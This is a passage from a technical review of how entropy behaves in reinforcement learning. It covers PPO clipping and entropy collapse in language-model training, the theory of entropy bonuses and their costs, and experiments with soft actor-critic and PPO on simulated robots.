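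In *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) split the change in entropy into one part due to the reward and one due to each of PPO's two clipping limits. They found that the upper limit, which applies to tokens in good answers, lowers entropy, while the lower limit, which applies to tokens in bad answers, raises it.

Both limits mostly affect unlikely tokens. Suppose the model gives one token a probability of 0.95. That token can never reach the upper limit, because 0.95 × 1.2 is more than 1. If an update raises it to 0.965, the combined probability of the other tokens falls from 0.05 to 0.035, a drop of 30%. The lower limit then prevents the model from suppressing them further, which keeps entropy higher than it would otherwise be. If the update lowers the leading token to 0.935, the combined probability of the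 others rises by 30%. The upper limit then prevents the model from reinforcing them further, which keeps entropy lower.

This argument depends on one token being far more likely than the others at most positions. For plain policy-gradient updates and a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, Park and colleagues' proof requires the leading token to have a probability of about 99%. In a 3-billion-parameter model trained on school mathematics, the leading token reached that level at 63% of positions before training and 86% after 360 steps. When they trained a model from randomly initialised weights, which starts with nearly equal probabilities for all tokens, its entropy stayed roughly constant.

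Park and colleagues isolated the effect of clipping by giving answers random rewards. Because these rewards are unrelated to what the model wrote, they don't change entropy on average, except through second-order effects, so any consistent trend must come mainly from the clipping limits. With both limits at their usual 20%, entropy fell. Tightening the lower limit raised entropy, and tightening the upper limit reduced it. In another test, they made four copies of a model after its first update and varied only the clipping in the second. The upper limit lowered entropy by about 0.0015 nats and the lower limit raised it by about 0.0006, which explains why the usual symmetric limits reduce entropy overall.

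With real rewards, removing the upper limit again left entropy higher than keeping both limits, but entropy still fell during training, whereas it had risen in the same setting with random rewards. The reward therefore lowers entropy even without the upper limit, and the upper limit lowers it further. Consistent with this, Xu and colleagues' count of individual tokens showed that those reaching the upper limit tended to be ones whose updates would have increased entropy. Petrenko and colleagues found that rounding log-probabilities to 16 bits makes tokens reach the upper limit sooner, which reduces entropy further.

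Removing the upper limit also helped the model find a correct answer to more problems, though its accuracy on a typical attempt hardly changed. Park and colleagues measured pass@32, the chance that at least one of 32 sampled answers is correct, on four mathematics benchmarks. Over three runs with a 7-billion-parameter model, the average rose from 53.5% to 58.5%, while the average share of correct answers among the 32 went from 38.0% to 38.2%. Removing the lower limit reduced both averages.

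### What a fall can mean

A fall in entropy can mean that the agent has found the best action or that it has stopped exploring too soon. A diner who chooses one of two restaurants 99% of the time has an entropy of 0.056 nats whichever one it is, but averages 0.798 good meals per evening if it is the new one and 0.602 if it is the familiar one.

Some fall in entropy is necessary for a good result. Petrenko and colleagues note that a problem with finitely many states and actions always has a deterministic optimal policy.

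A fall in entropy can improve a model even without new information about which answers are right. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models with low entropy as the only reward. The model wrote four answers to each question, and those with less total token entropy received a higher reward, whether or not they were correct. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 24.9 to 42.9. GRPO, which used the correct answers, reached 42.1, and RLOO, a similar method, reached 43.9. Agarwal and colleagues also lowered the entropy directly, with one answer per question and about a thirteenth of the computation, and reached 40.2. They used a validation set to decide when to stop the reinforcement-learning runs, so those runs had some outside guidance.

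The training added no facts about mathematics, so the model must already have known much of what it needed. It exploited this knowledge by concentrating probability on its confident answers, which were more often right, and its scores rose. Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, proposed a similar method that does not use correct answers. *One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning* reports large gains from about ten training steps on a single question with no answer provided. For that study, a 7-billion-parameter model was pretrained on carefully filtered data to make sure it had not already seen the test problems.

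Minimising entropy fails when a model's confidence is a poor guide to whether its answers are right. On the same mathematics questions, Agarwal and colleagues used RLOO to raise the MATH500 score of Llama-3.1-8B, a model with weaker mathematical reasoning, from 40.6 to 52.0. Minimising entropy raised it only to between 41.0 and 42.2. When the task was to predict a person's values from their earlier statements, accuracy stayed at about 66%. Park and colleagues found that random rewards also reduced entropy in Qwen, Llama and Olmo models, but earlier work had found clear improvements in scores mainly for Qwen. The fall in entropy was useful mainly where the model's confident answers were good.

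Agarwal and colleagues cite earlier work in which training only to maximise entropy improved scores at first but then ruined the policy, so the early gains do not show that more randomness is better.

A fall in entropy is harmful when training concentrates on solutions the model already favoured and neglects others that are correct but less likely. Petrenko and colleagues describe the usual sign, which is that the chance of a single answer being correct rises while pass@k for larger k falls. In the 11 runs that Cui and colleagues averaged, 73% of the entropy loss and 76% of the improvement came in the first 200 of 2,400 steps. The model was exploiting what it knew in that period. The long plateau afterwards is harder to interpret, because a model would stop improving either if it had learned everything it could from the questions or if it no longer tried anything new.

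Cui and colleagues favour the second explanation and fitted a curve that predicts the final score from entropy. Petrenko and colleagues found that runs with low entropy throughout training ended with lower accuracy, while entropy differences confined to the last few steps had little effect. An early fall isn't always harmful, though. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, a method called GTPO drove entropy close to zero early in training, but the 7-billion-parameter model still solved 71.0% of MATH500, against 77.2% for the best method in the comparison.

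## What the entropy coefficient does to the best policy

An entropy bonus counteracts the fall in entropy by changing which policy is best. The best policy is then partly random instead of deterministic, and the coefficient α sets how random it is.

### One decision

For an agent that makes a single choice, the objective with a bonus is

J(π) = Σ π(a) r(a) + α H(π)

where r(a) is the average reward for action a. The coefficient works as an exchange rate. At α = 0.1, one extra nat of entropy is worth giving up 0.1 of reward. The policy with the highest J is a softmax of the rewards:

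π*(a) = exp(r(a)/α) / Z, with Z = Σ exp(r(a)/α)

Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017), in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*, prove this using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another:

KL(π‖π*) = Σ π(a) ln(π(a)/π*(a))

It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. Replacing ln π*(a) with r(a)/α − ln Z and rearranging gives

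J(π) = α ln Z − α KL(π‖π*)

The first term is the same for every policy, so J is highest when the divergence is zero, which means π = π*.

The ratio of the probabilities of two actions is exp((r(a) − r(b))/α), so only the difference between their rewards matters. The table shows the best policy for two actions whose rewards differ by 0.1.

| α | Probability of the better action | Entropy (nats) | Reward lost per choice |
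|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.995% | 0.0005 | 0.0000045 |
| 0.1 | 73.1% | 0.582 | 0.027 |
| 1 | 52.5% | 0.692 | 0.048 |

Tossing a coin would lose 0.05, so at α = 1 the agent almost ignores the reward.

If every reward is ten times as large, the difference becomes 1, and with α = 0.1 the policy now chooses the better action 99.995% of the time. Raising α to 1 brings this back to 73.1%. Schulman, Chen and Abbeel note that rescaling the rewards can replace the coefficient. A value of α that works well on one task therefore may not work well on another with a different reward scale.

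The effect of α also depends on the number of actions. With two actions and a reward difference of 0.1, α = 0.0455 gives the better one a probability of 90%. With 149,999 other actions, each 0.1 worse than the best, the same α gives the best action a probability of 0.006%. Raising that to 90% requires an α of about 0.007.

### Many decisions

When an agent acts repeatedly, a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. A reward k steps ahead has a weight of γ^k, and all the weights together add up to 1/(1−γ). The objective becomes the expected value of

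Σ γ^t × (r_t + α H(π(·|s_t)))

The value functions then have to include future entropy as well as future reward, and the literature calls them soft:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ × average of V(s′)

V(s) = Σ π(a|s) Q(s,a) + α H(π(·|s))

Here s′ is the next state. The best policy has the same form as before, with Q in place of the reward, and its value is

V(s) = α ln Σ exp(Q(s,a)/α)

This expression is a soft version of the maximum. It is at least as large as the highest Q and exceeds it by at most α ln|A|, where |A| is the number of actions. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) explains that the soft maximum approaches the ordinary maximum as rewards grow.

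Including future entropy makes states with many acceptable actions more valuable. Suppose one door leads to a room with a single exit worth 1.0, and another leads to a room with ten exits worth 0.8 each. With α = 0.1 and no discounting, the room with ten exits has a soft value of 0.8 + 0.1 × ln 10 = 1.03. The best policy enters it 57.5% of the time, although every exit there has a lower reward.

Many policy-gradient programs use a simpler bonus that covers only the current step. They add the gradient of the current state's entropy to the update, without adding entropy to the returns. In the example, the doors are then worth 1.0 and 0.8, and the agent enters the room with ten exits only 11.9% of the time. Its average reward is 0.98, compared with 0.89 when future entropy counts.

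Schulman, Chen and Abbeel call the current-step version "naive" and the other "proper", because only the second follows the gradient of the full objective. According to *Policy Optimization Reinforcement Learning with Entropy Regularization* (Liu, Gu and Liu, 2020), both use the same policy loss and differ only in whether the value estimates include entropy. A3C and PPO normally use the naive version, and soft actor-critic uses the proper one. Schulman, Chen and Abbeel compared the two on Atari video games with α = 0.01, using settings tuned for the naive version. The proper version did as well as the naive one, or possibly better.

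### When the bonus pays for delay

An entropy bonus on future rewards can also change how long an agent takes to finish. *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?* (Yu, Zhang and Xu, 2022) shows this with a chain of five positions. The agent starts at the left end and loses 0.05 for every step it takes before reaching the right end, where it finishes. Its action is a number between −1 and 1, and only numbers above 0.8 move it to the right.

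A uniform policy over this range has an entropy of 0.693 nats. With α fixed at 0.2, it collects a bonus of 0.14 per step, which exceeds the penalty of 0.05. The agent therefore gains reward by staying on the chain, and soft actor-critic made hardly any progress. When Yu and colleagues removed entropy from the value estimates but kept it in the policy update, the agent learned the task. Subtracting the running average of the bonus also worked. In a version of the chain that never ends, all three methods succeeded, since the agent keeps collecting the bonus after it reaches the right end.

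The same thing happened with a simulated two-legged robot that earned reward for walking forward. Under soft actor-critic, the robot learned to do the splits and stay in place until the time limit of 1,600 steps, which earned more entropy bonus. The version without entropy in the value estimates was consistently among the best. With continuous actions, entropy can also be negative, in which case each extra step adds a penalty and the agent has a reason to end the episode early.

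In *Entropy Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, Ma (2022) gives a general reason for these distortions. An extra reward is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged only if it has the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ assigns a number to each state. These rewards largely cancel out along a path. Entropy bonuses do not have this form, so they can accumulate.

### How much reward the bonus can cost

For an agent with a finite number of actions, the loss has a simple upper limit. Cen, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Fast Global Convergence of Natural Policy Gradient Methods with Entropy Regularization*, state it as

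lost value ≤ α ln|A| / (1 − γ)

The proof compares the optimal policy with the entropy bonus in the objective to the optimal policy without it. The first policy scores at least as high as the second on reward plus bonus. The second policy's bonus is never negative, and the first policy's bonus is at most α ln|A| per step, or α ln|A|/(1−γ) in total. The first policy's total reward is therefore at most α ln|A|/(1−γ) lower than the second's.

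With four actions and α = 0.01, the limit on the loss is 1.39 for γ = 0.99 and 13.9 for γ = 0.999. If the agent can earn up to 1 at every step, its total discounted reward can reach 100 in the first case and 1,000 in the second, so the loss is at most 1.4% of the maximum in both. When reward is rare, the loss can be a larger share. An agent that can earn only a single reward of 1, at the end of a long episode, could lose all of it, because even the limit of 1.39 is more than it could earn.

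The number of actions has a weaker effect because it enters through its logarithm. Going from four actions to 150,000 multiplies the limit by 8.6. However, the number of combinations grows quickly when an agent makes several choices at once. A robot with ten settings for each of six joints has a million actions, so ln|A| is six times as large as for one joint.

The limit is often far above the real loss. In the two-action example, halving α from 0.02 to 0.01 halves the limit, but the loss falls by a factor of about 150. Müller and Cayci (2024), in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, prove that this is typical for finite problems, where the loss shrinks roughly like e^(−Δ/α) and Δ depends on the problem. With a single decision, Δ is the reward difference between the best action and the next best. Once α is well below that difference,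 the bonus causes almost no loss.

This reassurance does not extend to continuous actions, where entropy can be negative and the proof fails. Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025), in *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization*, give an example in which the agent first picks a number between −1 and 1. Negative numbers lead to a good state, and the others lead to a bad one. In the good state, actions between −0.1 and 0.1 give a reward of 1 and all others give −20. In the bad state, every action gives −1.

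To act well in the good state, an agent has to keep its action within an interval of length 0.2, which limits its entropy to about ln 0.2 = −1.61. In the bad state it can act uniformly over the whole range, with an entropy of ln 2 = 0.69. The good state gives 2 more reward but 2.30 less entropy, so at α = 1 the bad state has the higher soft value. Soft actor-critic settled in the middle of the wrong half of the range, while PPO learned the right choice.

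More training would not have helped, because the wrong choice maximizes the objective with the bonus. Lowering α below about 0.87 would reverse the preference. Zhang, Chang and Gao also prove more generally that, in any environment with continuous actions, inserting extra states can make the best policy under the bonus arbitrarily bad at a chosen state without changing the true best policy.

### A pull towards the uniform policy

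The bonus can also be read as a penalty for moving away from the uniform policy. If every action has a probability of 1/|A|, the divergence from that policy is KL(π‖uniform) = ln|A| − H(π), and therefore

α H(π) = α ln|A| − α KL(π‖uniform)

An entropy bonus and a penalty on KL divergence from the uniform policy differ only by the constant α ln|A|, so they produce the same best policy in a single decision. Over many steps, the constant can change the best policy if the agent can influence episode length. With four actions and α = 0.1, a uniform policy receives 0.139 per step from the bonus and zero from the penalty.

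Schulman, Chen and Abbeel tested the bonus and the penalty in a soft version of Q-learning on Atari games. The version with the bonus seemed to do slightly better than ordinary Q-learning, and the one with the penalty did worse. They concluded that the benefit may have come from the small constant, which encourages longer episodes, and not from the randomness itself. The evidence is thin, with two runs per game.

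A penalty can also use a reference policy π₀ that isn't uniform. The best single decision is then

π*(a) = π₀(a) exp(r(a)/α) / Z

where Z again makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the reference chooses the better of two actions only 10% of the time, and the rewards differ by 0.1. At α = 0.1, the best policy chooses the better action 23% of the time, compared with 73% under the entropy bonus. At α = 0.01, it does so 99.96% of the time. As α grows, the policy approaches the reference instead of a uniform choice. If the reference gives an action zero probability, no reward can bring that action back.

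An entropy bonus always favours more randomness, whereas a penalty for drifting from a reference policy favours less if the reference is nearly deterministic. GRPO penalizes drift from a reference model. For a language model with a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, a pretrained model is a much more useful policy to stay close to than a uniform policy, which would write random text.

A good reference also reduces the possible loss. Müller and Cayci bound this loss by α times the divergence of the best policy from the reference, averaged over the states that the best policy visits. With a uniform reference over 150,000 tokens, a deterministic best policy has a divergence of 11.9 per step. If the reference gives the best token a probability of one half at each position, the divergence is 0.69.

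### Faster learning, towards a different policy

In theory, an entropy bonus can help for a reason that has little to do with exploration. Without it, the policy update is slow to strengthen a good action that the policy rarely chooses.

*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with three actions that have rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. It uses the exact gradient, so sampling noise does not affect the results. From starting probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, the policy was close to the best one after 100 steps. With the first two probabilities swapped, the policy first moved towards the second-best action and took more than 7,000 steps to leave it.

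An entropy bonus adds α times an action's surprise to its reward, so rarer actions get a larger bonus. Suppose a policy chooses the second-best of three actions 98% of the time and each of the other two 1% of the time. The best action's advantage is 0.107 without the bonus and 0.556 with α = 0.1, which makes the push towards the best action about five times as strong.

Mei and colleagues prove that without an entropy bonus, the lost reward shrinks in proportion to 1/t after t steps, and that no constant learning rate up to 1 can do better. Cutting the loss to a tenth therefore takes about ten times as many steps. With a bonus, the distance to the best regularised policy shrinks exponentially, so each tenfold reduction takes roughly the same number of additional steps.

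The constants in these rates can be very unfavourable. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) describes problems in which the plain method needs exponentially many steps, or more, to get reasonably close to the best policy. These delays again come from good actions with probabilities near zero. Cen and colleagues point out that the theory for the ordinary gradient with an entropy bonus doesn't rule them out either.

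Cen and colleagues obtained clearer results for the natural policy gradient, which measures the size of an update by how much it changes the policy rather than the parameters. For a single decision, the bound on the error in the log-probabilities shrinks by a factor of 1 − ηα at each step, where η is the learning rate. They used the same three rewards as Mei and colleagues, with η = 0.1. The bound halves every 69 steps at α = 0.1 and about every 7 steps at α = 1.

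But the faster run leads to a worse policy. The best policy at α = 1 earns 0.80 on average, compared with 0.97 at α = 0.1 and 1.0 for always taking the best action. *Linear Convergence of Entropy-Regularized Natural Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2021) extends the exponential rate to policies whose logits are weighted sums of features, up to an error that depends on how well those features fit the problem.

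One remedy is to choose a small α from the start. Cen and colleagues set α = (1−γ)ε / (4 ln|A|) to stay within ε of the best value. With four actions and γ = 0.99, this formula gives an α of about 0.0018 for a loss of at most 1 out of a possible 100. Mei and colleagues analyse another remedy, which trains with the bonus first and then switches it off. By then the best action is at least as likely as any other, so the policy no longer gets stuck, though progress in the second stage slows to the 1/t rate. The length of the first stage depends on the difference between the best and second-best rewards, which the agent doesn't know. Mei and colleagues also consider lowering α gradually, but prove only partial results.

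Müller and Cayci combine the two sources of error for the natural policy gradient. After k steps, the bias from the bonus is roughly e^(−Δ/α) and the error from unfinished training is roughly e^(−ηαk). Raising α increases the bias but reduces the training error. The best compromise is an α proportional to 1/√k, which makes the total error shrink exponentially in √k.

They also found that using a bonus is closely related to stopping training early. For a single decision, the natural policy gradient without a bonus, started from a uniform policy, reaches probabilities proportional to exp(ηt × r(a)) after t steps. This is exactly the best policy for a bonus with α = 1/(ηt). For example, an agent that stops after 100 steps with η = 0.1 has the same policy as one that trains to convergence with α = 0.1.

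Most of these results assume exact gradients, and Mei and colleagues also assume that training has some chance of starting in any given state. Under those conditions the agent doesn't need to explore, just as in the grid world of Ahmed and colleagues.

### The bonus takes no account of uncertainty

The best policy under an entropy bonus depends on the rewards and on α. When the agent doesn't know the rewards, it uses its estimates, and the formula has no term for how reliable they are. Suppose a diner has had 600 good meals in 1,000 visits to a familiar restaurant and three in five visits to a new one. Both averages are 0.6, so the best policy chooses each restaurant half the time. It would do the same if the diner had also had 600 good meals in 1,000 visits to the new restaurant, even though another visit there would then be far less informative.

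Mei and colleagues acknowledge this limit, saying that the exploration entropy encourages is not sensitive to epistemic uncertainty, or uncertainty from a lack of data. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, 2020) shows how much this can reduce an agent's reward. In its example, the first of N actions gives a reward of 1, the second gives either 2 or −2, and the rest give slightly less than 1. The agent knows everything except whether the second action gives 2 or −2. If it has more than a few choices ahead, it should try that action once, then keep choosing it if the reward is 2 and otherwise return to the first.

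Suppose nine actions each pay 1 and a tenth always pays either 2 or −2, with both equally likely. The tenth action has an expected reward of 0, so a softmax policy favors the other nine. The agent tries the tenth about once in 200,000 choices when the entropy coefficient α is 0.1, and about once in 25 when α is 1. But if the action turns out to pay 2, the policy at α = 1 still chooses it only 23% of the time, because the high coefficient that made the agent likely to try it also keeps later choices largely random.

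*Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (2023) makes the same criticism for tasks that require exploration over many steps, and notes that soft Q-learning can do poorly even in simple ones. Other methods include the agent's uncertainty in the objective. *EUBRL* (2025), for example, rewards the agent for its uncertainty about an action and gives more weight to the estimated reward as evidence accumulates.

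## What changing the coefficient did in games and robot control

In experiments with video games and simulated robots, an entropy bonus helped in some tasks and ruined performance in others. Some of the benefit may come from making the problem easier to optimise.

### The settings in A3C and PPO

The best-known entropy coefficients come from A3C (2016) and PPO (2017). Mnih and colleagues trained A3C with α = 0.01 on Atari games and α = 0.0001 on simulated robots. Schulman and colleagues trained PPO with α = 0.01 on Atari games and no entropy bonus on simulated robots.

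At α = 0.01, the bonus matters mainly between actions of nearly equal value. If two actions differ by 0.02, the best policy under the bonus picks the better one 88% of the time. For a robot, suppose the reward drops by k(a − m)²/2 as the action a moves away from the best action m. A normal policy centred on m then loses kσ²/2 on average and gains α ln σ from the bonus, so the best standard deviation is

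σ = √(α/k)

With k = 1, this is 0.01 at α = 0.0001 and 0.45 at α = 0.2, a common setting for soft actor-critic.

Mnih and colleagues tuned the learning rate and gradient clipping on six Atari games, then kept every setting fixed for all 57. They reported that the entropy bonus improved exploration, but the main paper includes no run without it. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Goal Achievement Guided Exploitation* that the best α depends on the task's local optima as well as on the reward scale and the number of action components.

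### A large comparison on simulated robots

In *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) trained more than 250,000 agents to find out which of over 50 design choices affect PPO and similar methods. The agents controlled five robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator: the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Walker2d, the running HalfCheetah, the four-legged Ant and the Humanoid.

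One group of experiments compared ways to restrain the policy, using 4,000 random configurations per robot and training three agents with each. A configuration had no restraint, a penalty with a fixed weight, or a constraint whose weight adjusted itself during training. The restraint acted on entropy or on one of four measures of how much the policy differed from another distribution. The fixed entropy coefficients ranged from 0.00001 to 0.003. Random sampling gives roughly 270 configurations per robot with a fixed-weight entropy bonus and 1,330 with no restraint.

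None of the regularizers helped significantly on four of the five robots. On HalfCheetah all the constraints helped, the entropy constraint most of all, but the gain hardly depended on the entropy level it required. Andrychowicz and colleagues therefore attributed the gain to the constraint's strong initial push, before its coefficient had adjusted.

The researchers suggested two reasons why the bonus made so little difference. PPO's clipping already keeps the policy from changing too fast, and their agents started with a well-chosen amount of randomness, so they may not have needed a bonus to preserve it. In a separate experiment, performance was very sensitive to the initial standard deviation of the actions. A value of 0.5 worked best on every robot except Hopper, which did better with a higher value.

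The design may also hide some benefits. The largest coefficient was less than a third of the Atari setting, so the experiment does not test strong bonuses. The score was averaged over all of training, and the agents still chose actions with some randomness during evaluation. A slow start and remaining randomness therefore both lowered the score of an agent that explored early and performed well later.

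### An experiment in which the agent collects no data

Ahmed and colleagues' grid world is the clearest test of whether the benefit has to come from exploration. The agent starts in the top-left corner of a 5 × 5 grid. In Ma's description of the task, the reward is 4.5 in the top-right corner and 5 in the bottom-left. Always going right is a local optimum, because small changes to that policy make it worse, but always going down gives a higher reward.

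Ahmed and colleagues calculated the exact gradient from how often the policy would visit each cell and how much each move would earn on average, summed over all cells and moves. Even with the exact gradient, training from about 25% of random starting policies ended at the smaller reward. When they added an entropy bonus and reduced it during training, none did.

The bonus cannot have helped by gathering new data, because the calculation already included the result of every move in every cell.

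Even with complete information, the gradient may not be useful, because it weights each outcome by how often the policy would reach it. The direct route to the larger reward is four moves down. A policy that goes down 1% of the time in each cell along the way completes that route once in 100 million attempts, while one that goes down 25% of the time completes it once in 256. The calculation includes the larger reward in both cases, but the reward has almost no effect on the first policy's update, and keeping the policy random preserves that effect.

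Ahmed and colleagues also examined the shape of the objective, meaning how the score changes with the policy's parameters. Starting from the original parameters, they moved a small distance in a random direction and the same distance in the opposite direction, and calculated the score at both points. The difference between the two scores gives the slope in that direction, and their sum minus twice the original score gives the curvature.

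At the worse solution, the slope was negligible, and no sampled direction improved the score. On a straight line through parameter space from the worse solution to the better one, the score first dropped into a deep valley. With an entropy bonus, many directions from the worse solution improved the score. When the researchers also mixed some uniformly random choices into the policy, the valley disappeared, and in some cases the score rose all the way along the line. They concluded that entropy had made the objective smoother and easier to climb.

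### Noisier policies in Hopper and Walker

Ahmed and colleagues then tested whether the same thing happens on Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah. They fixed the standard deviation σ of the actions instead of adding an entropy bonus, and trained only the mean, which was a weighted sum of the robot's sensor readings. A policy with σ = 1 has 2.30 nats more entropy per joint than one with σ = 0.1. To compare the policies fairly, they switched off the noise for evaluation.

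On Hopper and Walker2d, the noisier policies learned faster, and their average final reward was 2 to 8 times that of policies with σ = 0.1. The best learning rate was 10 times as large at σ = 1 as at σ = 0.1. On HalfCheetah, noisier policies learned somewhat faster, but the final reward was similar at every noise level.

Noise in a policy's actions can smooth the objective, so that small changes in the mean action affect the expected reward. Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 if its action is above 1, and nothing otherwise. A policy with a mean of 0 and σ = 1 succeeds 16% of the time, and raising the mean by 0.1 increases this to 18%. With σ = 0.1, the chance of success is about 10⁻²³, and the same change in the mean has practically no effect.

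Ahmed and colleagues found that early in training on Hopper, the curvature in the direction of improvement fluctuated much more when the policy's noise, σ, was low than when it was high. A fixed learning rate has to be small enough for the sharpest part of the objective, so steadier curvature allows larger steps. On HalfCheetah, noise hardly changed the curvature. Around one poor Hopper policy with no noise, the objective curved downwards in 84% of random directions, which suggests a local peak. At σ = 1, almost all the curvature was too small to distinguish from measurement error. With high noise, the score rose steadily along a straight line from that policy to a better one, but this did not happen for every pair of policies.

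This evidence is weaker than the grid-world result because the agents estimated their gradients from episodes, so a noisier policy also collected more varied data. The learning rate is also hard to interpret. Each sampled term in the gradient of a normal policy is typically 1/σ in size, so the terms are about ten times as large at σ = 0.1 as at σ = 1, which alone is a reason to take smaller steps. Ahmed and colleagues argue that rescaling cannot be the whole explanation, because the noisier policies also improved faster. They trained five agents per setting and say that this is too few for fine comparisons. When a policy has many parameters, random directions can also miss a rare path upwards.

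Results on HalfCheetah differ across studies. Ahmed and colleagues found that it benefited least from noise among the robots they tested, while Andrychowicz and colleagues found that it was the only one that benefited from entropy. Ma added the entropy of the next state to the reward and reported better learning curves on every task tested, including HalfCheetah, for both PPO and an older method, TRPO. On HalfCheetah and Swimmer, large starting coefficients did worse than small ones, and reducing the coefficient α during training worked better than keeping it constant, although a small constant also did well.

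Ahmed and colleagues held the noise constant throughout training, whereas the self-adjusting constraint and Ma's decaying coefficient both encouraged entropy most strongly at the start. Encouraging entropy temporarily could help an agent that constant noise does not, but no experiment compared the two on the same HalfCheetah agent.

### Entropy in the value estimates and in the policy update

Soft actor-critic uses entropy in both the policy update and the value estimates, and Yu and colleagues tested whether an agent needs both. Their SACLite variant removes entropy from the value estimates, and their SACZero variant subtracts the running average of the entropy reward.

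On the chain task and the two-legged robot, entropy in the value estimates had rewarded agents for taking longer to finish. Adjusting α automatically reduced this problem but did not remove it. On the chain, soft actor-critic eventually succeeded every time, but it took longer than the other two versions, and its value estimates rose too high before falling to the correct level. The robot began doing the splits after about 1 million steps. The entropy reward had mostly faded by 1.2 million steps, but the robot was still recovering at 2 million.

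Yu and colleagues then compared the versions on 26 tasks, with nine random seeds per method. Unless noted otherwise, α started at 1 and adjusted automatically. The table shows how SACLite compared with soft actor-critic.

| Tasks | Number | SACLite compared with soft actor-critic |
|---|---|---|
| Robot arm: reach, push, slide, pick and place | 4 | Much better at pushing and at picking and placing |
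| Two walking courses, a lunar lander and a racing car | 4 | Better on both walking courses |
| Hopper, Ant, Walker2d and HalfCheetah | 4 | About the same |
| DeepMind control suite | 8 | Much better on 3, almost the same on 5 |
| Navigation with safety limits | 6 | Faster on all; more successful at pushing |

The robot-arm tasks have no natural end, so the entropy bonus could not have rewarded the agent for delaying. Yu and colleagues considered two other explanations. As α shrinks, the average entropy reward keeps changing, so the value estimates have to keep adjusting. The entropy reward may also make some states look better than they are, which leads the agent away from the task.

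SACZero helps to separate the effects of the moving target and the distorted task, because it removes the moving average but still favours states with more entropy than usual. When the robot arm had to push an object, SACZero did about as well as SACLite, which suggests that the moving target was the problem. In the sliding and pick-and-place tasks, SACZero did clearly worse than SACLite, so the entropy reward was also distorting those tasks. On the DeepMind tasks, SACZero was no better than ordinary soft actor-critic, which Yu and colleagues again attributed to the distortion.

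Entropy in the policy update seems to matter more than entropy in the value estimates. On the harder walking course, which has obstacles and pits, SACLite did worse when α started at 0.1 instead of 1. Yu and colleagues concluded that the bonus in the policy update provides most, and perhaps all, of the benefit. But they never removed it completely, so their results show that entropy in the value estimates is often unnecessary but give weaker evidence of how much the remaining bonus contributes.

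### Tasks that need precise actions

The damage can be greater when a task leaves little room for error. Zhang and colleagues, who built the toy problem with a good state and a bad one, also tested realistic control tasks in *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization*. They compared soft actor-critic at α = 0.2 with PPO without an entropy bonus, using five random seeds.

Soft actor-critic did worse on three tasks:

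- A car travelling at high speed had to brake and steer onto a curved track.
- A quadrotor had to follow a straight path while the agent controlled the speed of each of its four rotors.
- A four-legged robot had to walk while the agent controlled eight joints.

It did better on Hopper, on balancing a swinging two-part arm upright, and on a task where the agent has to go around a wall.

The quadrotor results show that precision was the difficulty. Zhang and colleagues found that soft actor-critic quickly learned to fly a simplified model in which the agent controlled only total thrust and forward tilt. When the agent had to control four rotors independently, soft actor-critic always failed, while PPO succeeded.

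In such tasks, the best policy has to be nearly deterministic at critical moments. A small mistake can lead to a state the agent cannot recover from, where every action is about equally bad. As in the toy problem, the entropy bonus can then make the bad state look better than the good one.

The formula for the best σ shows how large this effect can be. If one state needs actions ten times as precise as another, its best σ is a tenth as large. At α = 0.2, its entropy bonus is then 0.2 × ln 10 = 0.46 lower per action component. For a quadrotor with one action component per rotor, the difference is 1.84 per step. If drifting off course reduces the reward by less than that, drifting scores higher under the objective with the bonus.

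Zhang and colleagues confirmed this by training two value networks, one with entropy in its estimates and one without, on the experience that soft actor-critic had collected. At a moment when the car was about to leave the track, the network with entropy favoured an action that took the car further off course. The network without it gave high values only to a small region of actions that steered the car back, and PPO had learned one of these. The data therefore contained the information needed to act correctly, but the entropy in the value estimates obscured it.

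They then changed the algorithm to use the network without entropy in any state where the two networks differed greatly. The new version, SAC-AdaEnt, still includes entropy in the policy update, so in those states it works much like Yu and colleagues' SACLite. The table shows average scores, where higher is better, with standard deviations. Soft Q-learning is another algorithm that rewards future entropy.

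| Algorithm | Car | Quadrotor | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic, α = 0.2 | −2,004 ± 868 | −475 ± 245 | 3,484 ± 324 |
| Soft actor-critic, self-adjusting α | −1,552 ± 637 | −667 ± 233 | 2,572 ± 901 |
| SAC-AdaEnt | −1,250 ± 725 | −248 ± 45 | 3,285 ± 958 |
| Soft Q-learning | −2,715 ± 453 | −6,083 ± 1,632 | 2,998 ± 158 |
| Soft Q-learning with the same change | −2,078 ± 267 | −4,499 ± 864 | 3,116 ± 25 |

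On the quadrotor, SAC-AdaEnt roughly halved the penalty. On the car, the improvement was about as large as the variation between runs, so it is less certain. Adjusting α automatically helped on the car but hurt on the quadrotor and Hopper, probably because a single α for every state cannot be low at critical moments and high elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues don't propose SAC-AdaEnt as a practical algorithm because reliably comparing the two networks is unrealistic when actions have many components.

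The comparison between soft actor-critic and PPO is less informative about the effect of the entropy bonus, because the two algorithms differ in many other ways. For example, soft actor-critic learned from a store of up to a million past steps, while PPO used only its latest 2,048.

### What the bonus buys in robustness

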